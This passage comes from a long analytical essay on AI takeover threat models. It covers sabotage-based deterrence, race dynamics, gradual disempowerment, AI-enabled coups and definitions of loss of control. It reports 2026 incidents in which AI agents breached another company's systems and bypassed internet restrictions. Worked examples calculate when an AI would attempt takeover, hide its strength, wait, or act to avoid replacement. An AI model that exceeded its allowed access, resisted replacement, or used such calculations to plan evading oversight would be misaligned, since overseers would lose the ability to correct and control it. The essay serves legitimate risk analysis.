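The main proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* relies on the possibility of attacks on AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state building superintelligence threatens every other state, because it might lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, such as interfering with training, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this response, none will try to build superintelligence. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

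One advantage of sabotage as a defence against AI takeover is that the saboteur only needs to know that the AI is becoming too powerful, not whether it is misaligned.

It may be hard for a state even to find out whether a rival is developing dangerous AI. States can more or less count the missiles and bombs that nuclear deterrence depends on, but a new algorithm leaves no trace in the air for aircraft to sample. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state firing missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced system there. They also point out that the threat of attack works only if leaders on both sides already believe that advanced AI is extremely dangerous or could decide who rules the world. A government that thinks of AI as ordinary software won't expect anyone to risk a war over it.

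Milder attacks might also stop working, because AI could help companies repair their software and guard their buildings until hacking and covert sabotage became almost impossible. That would leave only missiles, and a threat to start a war is dangerous and hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop what looks like harmless activity. They add that this might change if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion, since the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

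Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect deterrence of this kind to be temporary at best. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build dangerous systems without enormous data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. States might also train their AI systems to defeat powerful enemies, which would encourage the desire for power that states should fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, and even a few years' delay would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

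### When would states stop racing?

Whether any AI gets far ahead depends partly on whether governments try to make it happen. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe for both. A state that wins without a catastrophe receives a payoff of 1, and the loss from a catastrophe, *C*, can be much greater.

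As a simplified example, suppose two equally strong states are both pausing, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning, and the loser gets nothing. If one starts to race, it creates a 15% chance of catastrophe, but its chance of winning if there is no catastrophe rises to 90%. If victory is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −*C*, racing has an expected value of 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15 × *C*, compared with 0.5 for pausing. Pausing is therefore the better choice if the state thinks catastrophe is more than about 1.8 times as bad as victory is good.

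The full model produces four situations. Both states pause if they fear catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear defeat more. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. The leader may also pause while the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level, as the leading developers roughly are now.

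A pause in AI development is easier to keep when the winner of a race would gain less. The argument about capability levels could therefore help sustain a pause. If governments believed that a small lead would not let anyone dominate the world, they would have less reason to race for one.

The results depend heavily on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues take their 15% from surveys of AI researchers, but a president who thought the risk was 1% would have to see catastrophe as much worse before agreeing to stop. Rendall and colleagues describe an American government that talks a lot about winning and shows little concern about losing control of AI. They see no clear sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, but warn that it might start if it believed the United States was.

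### An AI without a country

Most of this work is about states that use AI. An AI acting for itself would begin without territory or soldiers. A government can build weapons openly and order people to guard them, but an AI would have to get them built without alerting the people who could switch it off, and they could do that without a military attack on its data centre. The United States can fail to win a war and survive, but an AI that failed once might not get another chance.

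An AI without a country is harder to deter than a state. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* notes that powerful states can deter one another but can't reliably deter non-state groups. An AI has no cities to threaten, and if it had copied itself to computers in many countries, nobody would know where to strike.

A country's defences could also protect an AI running there, as long as the government believed the AI was loyal. Other governments would hesitate to bomb data centres in the United States or China for fear of nuclear retaliation.

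Rendall and colleagues think people would have to stop a misaligned AI before it became superintelligent. They also describe how each side might strike first even if both would rather cooperate, because humans would fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand and the AI would expect humans to shut it down. An AI that struck early would have fewer resources of its own than one that waited, so seizing a state from within looks more plausible than building a rival army. Seizing a state would be much easier if people had already put AI in charge of its weapons, communications and administration.

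## Whether humans would still be in control when it happened

Matthew Barnett's timing clause requires one AI to capture essentially all power while humans still control events. But people who had already put AI in charge of their weapons and administration would have little control left. Whether an argument for takeover satisfies the clause therefore depends on what counts as control and on whether the takeover comes before or after such a handover.

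### What counts as control

Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern control over an AI model. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, also requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, point out that the European definition lacks this condition. The European definition therefore includes cases where a company loses control of a model and soon regains it.

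Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control more broadly, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They write that a farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. On this view, people don't have to direct every AI to be in control. They can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for instance if AI badly disrupts the food supply.

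Humans are still in control of both AI systems and the main course of events if they can stop those systems, correct them, replace them and decide what they are for. When a ministry uses AI to award disability benefits, for example, its staff can stop the AI if they can switch it off and still pay people. They can correct it if they would notice it refusing the wrong applicants and could make it change. They can replace it if they have another system or enough trained caseworkers. Humans still decide what the AI is for if a new law on who qualifies leads to different payments.

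According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), humans stay in control in practice only if they can detect, locate and interrupt a dangerous process, and their fallback arrangements still work when needed.

A minister could lose all of these abilities and still hold office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a scenario in which politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Citizens still vote, but their votes have little effect on what the state does. Officials have real rather than nominal authority if they can overrule the system when they disagree with it and the change lasts. A ministry could check this by running without its AI for a week each year.

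This standard doesn't require humanity to act as one. In the comments on Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, one reader asked whether any group of people today has the kind of control that everyone fears losing. Another replied that nobody can ensure that a given kind of research stops everywhere in the world. If the timing clause required that much control, it would already fail. A more reasonable test is whether human institutions, taken together, could still stop or replace the AI systems that matter most.

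### The point of no return

People can lose the chance to prevent a takeover long before it happens. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. He thinks this could come years before the usual milestones, such as the arrival of superhuman AI.

Stix and colleagues describe a similar condition, which they call a state of vulnerability. AI systems in this state have enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control, or could get them on their own, but nothing has yet triggered one. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction. Everything might work well for years in the meantime.

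Humans could lose control of an AI even if they could still switch it off. Suppose an AI runs a country's power grid, and it would take two years to train human operators and rebuild the manual controls. If the country could survive only two weeks without electricity, its government couldn't safely switch the AI off until that work was done.

The point of no return also depends on who is trying to prevent the takeover, so there may be no single day when everyone loses the chance to stop it. A government that can seize data centres has more time than a researcher who can only publish warnings.

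These two dates cause a problem for the timing clause. Gillen and Barnett expect a misaligned AI to obey until it can safely stop obeying. On the day it becomes strong enough to win, people can no longer stop it if it resists, but it still follows instructions, so they seem to have as much control as they had the day before. If control is judged by what humans can still do, it ends that day, even if the AI waits another three years before acting.

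A fairer reading of the clause is that humans must have had real control until the AI itself grew too strong for them. If the clause required real control right up to the attack, an AI that waited until it was too strong to stop could never satisfy it.

### When one AI takes power directly

An AI that escaped its developer and took over the world within a year or two would easily satisfy the clause, because people would still be running armies, courts and companies when it started. But a lead that took ten years to build, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, would give people time to hand over a great deal to AI, and the clause holds only if one AI pulls ahead of the world before the world comes to depend on AI.

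AI developers are likely to be among the first institutions to hand control to AI, and Anthropic already judges that its models lead about a quarter of its AI research. A developer might lose the ability to correct its own models while the government could still cut off its electricity. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that people can lose control at a lower level and keep it at a higher one. An AI might therefore dominate its developer first, leaving control with outsiders who knew much less about the AI.

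### When people hand over decisions first

In the next scenario, humans lose control to many AIs, and one AI later defeats the others. Kulveit and colleagues explain how humans could lose control without any AI plotting against them.

They argue that economies and states serve people for two reasons. The first is that people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that economies and states need people. About 60% of American output goes to workers, and consumer spending, much of it from wages, makes up about 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

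If AI did most of this work, the second kind of influence would fade, and so would much of the first. For example, a strike would put little pressure on an employer who didn't need the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to respond less to what those citizens want.

Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that has people review every decision is slower than one that lets AI decide, and it may go out of business. A country that keeps human commanders may fear one that replaces them with AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, so a few years later there may be nobody to take the work back. Humans would then be unable to replace the AI systems, even though nobody had decided to give up that ability.

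Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments try to protect people from such an economy, they can shift the problem from the economy to the state. If a state taxes AI companies and gives everyone an income, it no longer relies on its citizens for revenue, even though they now depend on it for their living.

How badly people would fare is uncertain. Under what the paper calls relative disempowerment, they might be richer than today but lose their say over the economy's direction. Under absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems had more profitable uses for them. The timing clause concerns whether humans are in control, so relative disempowerment would be enough to make it false.

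*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that gradual scenarios assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. This is a serious weakness, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bank failures and new governments, any of which might cut off the money and electricity that AI needs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion before that happens. They make a good case that competition pushes towards a handover, but they don't establish that the handover would be complete, and the labour share of American output has stayed near 60% through more than a century of automation. They answer that earlier machines left people other work to move into, while AI could do the new jobs as well.

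Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a similar gradual loss of control that ends suddenly. At first, AI helps institutions pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes instead of less crime. Meanwhile, some systems learn to seek influence, and behave well because that is how they get it. In a passage that Carlsmith quotes, Christiano expects the world to reach a point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack might then set off a series of failures, and systems that had cooperated would gain more by protecting their own position in the aftermath.

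One AI might still end up with nearly all power. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that a world with many powerful actors could later become a singleton if another technological leap gave one of them a decisive lead or if they united by treaty. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) think software encourages centralisation because one program, unlike a human brain, can be copied onto all available hardware. They say small differences between AIs may then compound until one dominates. However, whatever helps human followers keep up with leaders could help AI followers too.

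The winner in this case would take power from other AIs, so the condition that humans still be in control at the time would not be met, even though humans would already have lost everything that condition was meant to protect. Growiec and Prettner add that people would fare badly even if several AIs stayed evenly matched for a long time, so one AI's later victory might make little difference to people.

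### When a small group seizes power first

Humans could also lose control to other humans. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. AI that surpassed human experts and could run robots would remove this need.

The report describes three ways such AI could help a small group. A head of state could insist that military robots obey the president, without settling what they should do if an order is illegal. The leaders of an AI company could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Or they could build AI with secret loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would make later ones secretly loyal to him too, until some of them controlled weapons.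 The group might not need to control every weapon, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way.

Forethought thinks the danger is much greater if one developer is far ahead, but exists even if several companies are similarly advanced. If the coup took place in the country that led in AI, its leaders might eventually be able to dominate the rest of the world.

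If the AI really was loyal to the leader, the coup would produce a human dictatorship, perhaps a permanent one, rather than an AI takeover. If it had only pretended to be loyal, the coup might succeed for a while, "until the deceptively misaligned AI systems seize power themselves". This would be fairly easy for them, because to carry out the coup the leader would already have trusted AI with force and removed the soldiers and officials who might have resisted either him or the AI.

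In a literal sense, humans would still be in control when the AI took over, because a dictator would be in charge until then. But hardly anyone else would have had any control for some time. The dictator might not have had much either, since someone who has one army and can't tell whether it is loyal has only nominal authority over it.

Most of the useful precautions therefore have to be taken before the coup. Forethought recommends some safeguards that would also make it harder for an AI to seize a state, such as using several developers. It also recommends that weapons have remote off switches that don't rely on the AI's own judgement. It admits that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power.

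### Whether a later takeover would be our problem

If a transition comes after human control has ended, Matthew Barnett regards it as a problem for our AI descendants. This is reasonable as a rule of argument, because someone who claims that an AI will take power from humans has to show that humans will still have power at that point.

It is less convincing as a claim about what should concern people now. Billions of people may still be alive after human control ends, living on capital and pensions as Matthew Barnett expects. An AI that later escaped all competition would no longer need the laws that protected those incomes.

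People today also help determine who will face this problem later, because they choose which AIs to build, what goals to train into them and how their institutions share power. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives reasons to think such choices could last. AI systems don't die of old age and leave their work to successors who disagree with them. They could store their values with error correction and, if their goals drifted, restore an earlier copy.

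But Assadi's main concern is that competition may decide the future instead. He uses the rise of farming as an example. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but the same land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over it. Over thousands of years almost everyone became a farmer, although probably nobody would have chosen this for humanity. Competing AIs could change in the same way. If one AI spends part of its resources on keeping promises to humans and another spends everything on growth, the second may eventually replace the first.

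How long human influence lasts then depends on how reliably each generation of AI passes it on. If a goal has a 95% chance of surviving each new generation, it has about an 8% chance of surviving fifty. At 99.9% per generation, its chance of surviving fifty is about 95%. Error correction might make the higher reliability possible, but competition would make it harder to achieve.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could hold competition back: a world government, strong agreements between states, and defences good enough for each community to ignore its rivals. If competition decides the future whenever all three are absent, the chance that it does so is at least the chance that none of them appears. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance of appearing, assuming the ones before it have not, would put the chance that none appears at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

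This weakens the claim that people now can settle the matter for their successors, but it doesn't support leaving the matter to those successors. If human influence fades after a handover, people have more reason to decide carefully beforehand what to hand over, because they can do so only while they have control.

### The first critical try

Many people in AI safety say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to learn from it. Carlsmith ties this idea to the first moment when AIs could disempower all humans if they tried. After that moment, safety depends on what AIs choose to do, because it can no longer rest on what they are unable to do.

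He points out that people sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first try. They landed on the moon after practising each part of the mission where mistakes mattered less. The worry is that practice with weaker AIs may not carry over to stronger ones, since an AI too weak to win has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations. A single AI might be able to take over alone, or several might if they coordinated. AIs might also disempower humanity without coordinating if enough of them grabbed power separately, either within a short time or over a long one. If one AI escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second starts gaining power. They have much less chance of doing so if the escapes are three days apart, which could happen if both AIs were reacting to the same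 war.

He thinks people can and should try to avoid the first situation by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one AI. But this may require other powerful AIs, for example to defend computers against an AI hacker, and those defenders might be able to join the attacker and win.

A reader of the essay raised a case that none of the four covers, in which humans lose meaningful control before any AI or group of AIs could take over. The critical moment would then be the start of a process that people could not or would not stop. What has to go right the first time therefore depends on whether humans lose control before or after AI becomes able to take over.

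| Order of events | What has to go right the first time | Chances to learn from mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| One AI takes power directly | The first AI that could win alone does not try | Tests on weaker AIs, if stronger ones behave in the same way |
| People hand over decisions first | People notice a harmful handover while they can still reverse it | Many at first, then fewer as human skills disappear |
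| A small group seizes power first | Institutions block the coup, or else the group's AI turns out to be loyal | Failed coups before the seizure, very few afterwards |

People get the most practice when the handover is gradual, which is some reason for optimism. But because no single step looks like the critical one, they also get the least warning.

### Stopping AI in 2026

Events in 2026 tested whether the companies that run the most advanced AI systems can still stop them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI then contained the agents. It later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and, according to its *Path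 to Astra* (September 2026), kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, an agent in training at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its set limits in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 2026).

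These companies could clearly stop their own models, and were willing to lose time by doing so. Their detection was weaker, since OpenAI took a week after the July attack ended to trace it to its own agents. Pausing was also easy in these cases, because the models ran in data centres that the companies controlled or rented, and no hospital or army depended on an unfinished training run.

Competition makes long pauses harder. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a way around this problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He called for placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on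 the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

The other two steps need the agreement of people who don't want to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Google announced its new leading model, Gemini 4 Argon, within a week of OpenAI's September pause. The United States and China agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. This could help governments respond to an accident, but it doesn't let either country slow the other down.

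In all the pauses, the company that owned the models decided to stop them. A halt that a government ordered and the company opposed would be a harder test of human control, especially once banks, hospitals and the government itself relied on the model.

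## Why an AI might or might not attempt takeover against rivals

If no AI ever gets far enough ahead to ignore everyone else, an argument for expecting AI takeover has to assume that an AI would attempt it against strong rivals. Whether an AI would try depends on how its prospects in a fight compare with what it could get peacefully.

### Carlsmith's framework

Joe Carlsmith breaks the decision to attempt takeover into parts in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*. To make a rational attempt, an AI must be able to make plans and choose between them, its plans must determine what it does, and it must stick to a plan long enough to finish it. It must also consider takeover as an option, which requires knowing enough about the world to see how it might succeed.

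To attempt a takeover, an AI must also care, at least in part, about how its actions affect the world, and it must care about a future distant enough for a takeover to help. An AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs with most of these features because the features are useful. An AI that runs a company, for example, has to plan and care about results. He is less sure that AIs will care about the distant future, because many useful tasks are short.

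An AI with all these features would still have to prefer takeover to its best alternative. In Carlsmith's account, that depends on five things:

- how satisfied the AI would be with its best option short of takeover
- how much it would value the power it gained if it succeeded (its ambition)
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing (its inhibitions)
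- how likely it is to succeed
- how bad it would find a failed attempt

In a later essay, Carlsmith applies this to an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name, and she may dislike lying and stealing. If she is happy with her job and salary, she probably won't try it. The company can make this more likely by paying her well, securing the system or hiring honest people. Carlsmith thinks developers can likewise work on both an AI's motives and its options, without having to perfect either.

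When takeover is very easy, most of the five factors stop mattering. An AI that is almost certain to win doesn't have to consider failure, and if it has many ways to win, it can pick one that avoids whatever it objects to. It will then attempt takeover if it would gain anything by it. Carlsmith cites Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it made one. This makes sense only if takeover has practically no downside. If the attempt carried even a 1% risk that somebody would shut the AI down and destroy its paperclip, it would probably do better not to try.

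When an AI has rivals, the other factors matter again. Rivals lower its chance of success and close off some routes to power, so an AI averse to killing may not find a route that avoids it. Bostrom's argument that an AI would lack many of a government's inhibitions therefore addresses only one of the five factors. War against near-equals could also ruin what the AI hoped to gain. Carlsmith compares this to an invader who could capture a flourishing kingdom only by turning it into a nuclear wasteland. If the AI needs allies with different goals, it will also have to share what it wins.

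### A worked example

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over the world. Success would give it everything, valued at 1, and failure would give it nothing. Cooperating would give it a lasting 10% share of the world's resources.

Suppose the AI values resources linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good. A 20% chance of getting everything is then worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, while the 10% share it would get by cooperating is worth 0.1, so it attempts takeover. Another AI might value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. If it values a share at the share's square root, having everything is still worth 1, but a 10% share is worth √0.1, or about 0.32. This AI cooperates, and would attempt takeover only if its chance of success were above about 32%.

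Now suppose the second AI thinks there is an 80% chance that its developer will replace it with a model that has different goals before it gets its share. Cooperation is then worth 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.06, while an immediate attempt is still worth 0.2. The AI therefore attempts takeover, although it is no more ambitious and no more likely to win than before. Any chance of replacement above 37.5% would change its decision.

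The linear AI's decision can change too. If the fighting destroyed half of the world's resources, success would be worth 0.5 and the attempt only 0.1, no better than cooperating. If the AI saw failure as worse than having nothing, say at −0.2, the attempt would be worth 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04, and it would cooperate. It might see failure that way if people would respond to a failed attempt by undoing what it had already achieved.

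An AI's choice depends heavily on the assumption that it would get 10% of the world's resources without a takeover. AIs have no legal right to own anything today, and an AI that values resources linearly and expects only a millionth of them would prefer to attempt a takeover if its chance of total success were better than one in a million. The prospect of being replaced matters only if the AI cares what happens after it is gone and expects its successor to have different goals. Experiments in which current models learn that they will be replaced can test whether they behave as if they care.

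### Do agents seek power by default?

The example shows that two AIs in the same situation can make opposite choices because they value resources differently. Philosophers have recently examined how much anyone can predict about an AI without knowing its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers an agent whose goals are set at random, with no outcome favoured over any other. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can choose among a wider range of outcomes, or of gambles on outcomes. For several versions of this definition, he proves that power is generally useful to such agents. On the stronger versions, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the option that gives it more power.

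But many options can't be ranked in this way. Suppose the future could turn out in four ways. In one position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves each of the others with a sixth. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, because it can rule that one out. An agent that wants one particular outcome prefers the second, where it has a chance of a half rather than a third. Neither position gives more power regardless of what the agent wants, so we can't predict which it will choose just from knowing that agents tend to want power.

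Absolute power is an exception because an agent that can bring about any outcome it likes can't do better. Tarsney concludes that we can infer a lot from the usefulness of power about AIs with a good chance of near-absolute power, but perhaps relatively little about AIs in a world with many strong agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options. This is close to Matthew Barnett's distinction between the two alternatives. But it doesn't show that AIs with rivals would behave well. Tarsney leaves open how often an agent with random goals would gamble on gaining power if it had a limited chance of success and much to lose from failure, as it would in the second alternative.

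Earlier mathematical results appeared to give stronger support to the idea that AIs would seek power. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to such results. Tarsney agrees that they depend on fairly specific assumptions about the agent's goals and surroundings. He also points out that Thorstad's case mainly shows a lack of support for the claim rather than evidence against it.

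The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that an AI may have no reason to want extreme power if moderate power would serve its goals equally well, and that trying to disempower humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, reply that extreme power does help with goals that have no limit in space or time, such as maximising pleasure. An AI could also pursue power alongside more direct means of achieving its goals, much as people drink water to stay alive but also look after their health in other ways.

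On costs, they answer that disempowering humanity should be easy for a "sufficiently superior" AI. This may be right about an AI with no serious rivals, but it is no reason to expect a takeover attempt from an AI whose rivals are nearly as capable.

### Attacking now or waiting

Rivals can sharply lower an AI's chance of success. If an AI had an 80% chance of winning against humans alone, and each of three other AIs had an independent 50% chance of stopping it, its chance would fall to 10%. It might do better to wait, but only if it expects to gain on its opponents.

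The blogger titotal argues that rivalry would push many AIs to attack early, while still weak. titotal assumes that each AI wants everything for its own goal, so an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips can't compromise with one that wants pencils. An AI's chance of getting its way is then roughly its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of AIs that would fight for control afterwards.

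Suppose an AI's chance of defeating humanity starts at 1% and doubles every year, while the number of AIs starts at one and grows by half every year. After seven years, the AI would be sure to defeat humanity, but there would be about 17 AIs, so its overall chance of taking over would be about 6%. Waiting longer would only add competitors, so it should attack then. If the two growth rates are swapped, its overall chance falls from 1% to about 0.1% over the same seven years, so it should attack at once, even though it would almost certainly lose.

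The AIs that improve most slowly have the strongest reason to attack early. Software updates add to the pressure, because a new version with slightly different goals is a rival that replaces the old one. titotal therefore expects any slow takeover to come with plenty of warning, such as failed attacks and AIs sabotaging or informing on one another. If one AI came close to winning, the others might help humans stop it.

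titotal's argument is weak where it assumes that an AI gets either everything or nothing. An AI that could count on even 1% of the world's resources, and valued resources in proportion to their amount, would rather keep that share than risk it for a 0.1% chance of getting everything. The argument is more convincing for an AI that expects its developer to replace it within months. Developers do release new models that often, but it is unclear whether today's models have lasting goals that replacement would threaten.

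Waiting also helps only if the AI can make itself stronger, and it might be afraid to. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) describes an economy in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength and, Gans assumes, can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals. To gain strength, it would have to switch on an AI whose goal was to gather power, and that AI could then take whatever it liked from the paperclip-making AI.

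The paperclip AI would then face the same problem that humans face with AI. The new AI would have different goals and would want more resources than its maker could spare. It would be stronger, so it would take everything, and nobody would make paperclips. The paperclip AI does better if it leaves the new AI off and gets its resources by trade. It would be willing to switch on a research AI, which could not take anything from it. In Gans's model, people could therefore build a paperclip AI without fear of losing what they own.

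Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could order the new AI to hand over what it gathered and then stop, but he argues that the new AI would carry on because it could never be quite sure it had gathered enough. He acknowledges that the danger would return if an AI could improve itself directly while keeping its original goals. An AI could also copy itself, which might not require creating anything with a new goal. And an AI that expected to be replaced anyway might accept a small chance of controlling a stronger successor, as the AI in the worked example accepts a 20% chance of winning. The model is a good reason to expect some AIs to be careful about how they grow, but it is far from showing that they would stay weak.

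### Law and trade

Matthew Barnett thinks cooperation is usually a better choice than violence. In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he describes an AI that campaigns for the right to own its labour, sells its services and buys a huge number of paperclips. Going to war instead would use up a lot of its resources and give everyone else a reason to fight back, including AIs that cared nothing for humans but didn't want to be ruled by another AI. Someone might discover its plan too early, or it might lose. If war did break out, he expects AIs and humans to fight on both sides. He would call that a really bad war rather than an AI takeover.

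He also argues from experience that if powerful agents with different values always had good reason to seize power by force, we would have seen far more attempts than we have. The historical record is mixed. Wars of conquest were common for thousands of years, but most people and countries leave weaker neighbours alone most of the time, even when their values differ.

According to one argument, a takeover could be easy and still not be worth the trouble, because as an AI grows stronger, it can also get more through compromise and so has less to gain from force. One reader had interpreted this argument as only denying that takeover would be easy.

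Another reader expected AIs to place almost no value on the peaceful option, because their values would hardly overlap with ours and humans couldn't credibly promise them a share of the future. Such an AI would choose plans that looked harmless but improved its odds, much as Gillen and Barnett expect. Lawful trade might also earn an AI less than Matthew Barnett suggests. A commenter on Gillen and Barnett's paper pointed out that developers could train more AIs to compete for the same work, which would lower what each could earn.

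One participant in that discussion suggested that humans may eventually have so little to trade that AIs would gain more from mining cities for raw materials than from human labour. Matthew Barnett answered that people so weak would pose no threat, just as a minimum-wage worker is no threat to Jeff Bezos. That removes one reason to attack humans, but AIs might still want their land and energy.

He argues that AIs would need secure property too. If they took everything from humans because humans were weak, each AI would have to wonder who might be next. He compares this to confiscating the wealth of everyone over eighty, which would alarm younger people who expected to reach that age. AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones arrived, so they might want the same protection.

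This is a good reason for AIs to want property laws, but a weaker reason for them to include humans. European settlers in North America enforced contracts and land titles among themselves while they took land from Indigenous peoples, and their own property remained fairly secure. AIs could just as easily exclude humans. Matthew Barnett's argument is stronger if AIs differ so much in ability that the weaker ones fear being excluded next, or if many humans and AIs own businesses together and the law can't easily separate them.

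### Why a deal is usually better than war

Political scientists have a general theory of when rivals fight and when they compromise. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the puzzle that wars keep happening even though they are costly. Two sides that could foresee the costs should be able to find a deal that both prefer to war.

Suppose two sides are in dispute over something worth 1. The first side has a 0.6 probability of winning a war, and each side would lose 0.1 from fighting, whether or not it won. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the first side and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the second, for a total of 0.8. Both sides therefore prefer any deal that gives the first side between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. This bargaining range is 0.2 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

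If one side is stronger, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting shifts in its favour but doesn't disappear. Suppose an AI had a 95% chance of defeating humanity, and each side would lose the equivalent of 2% of what is at stake by fighting. Both would still prefer a deal that gave the AI between 93% and 97%. This supports Matthew Barnett's claim that an easy takeover can be worse than a compromise, but the compromise would leave humans with very little. The AI would also gain at most 4% of the total by making a deal instead of fighting, so a small misjudgement could lead it to attack.

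The theory also explains why the linear AI in the worked example attacks. It is offered a 10% share but has a 20% chance of winning. Any share above 20% would persuade it not to attack, and a smaller share would be enough if it would suffer losses even by winning.

Fearon argues that rational rivals might fight anyway, partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by hiding them. States often exaggerate their strength to get better terms. A misaligned AI would have more reason to understate its strength, because its developer would probably shut it down if it learned how dangerous the AI was. People might then never realise that they needed to offer the AI anything.

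The other main reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side can't guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Fearon also allowed for disputes over things that can't be divided. Powell (2006) found that a bargaining range exists even in these disputes, so they are commitment problems too. For example, the two sides could draw lots, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. The same applies to titotal's paperclip and pencil AIs, which could divide the universe or draw lots for it if each trusted the other to keep its word.

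### How shifting power destroys a deal

Powell shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war through a commitment problem. Suppose humans would have an 80% chance of defeating an AI today, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake by fighting. Humans could then expect 70% from fighting and the AI 10%, so both would prefer a lasting agreement that left humans with 75% and the AI with 25%.

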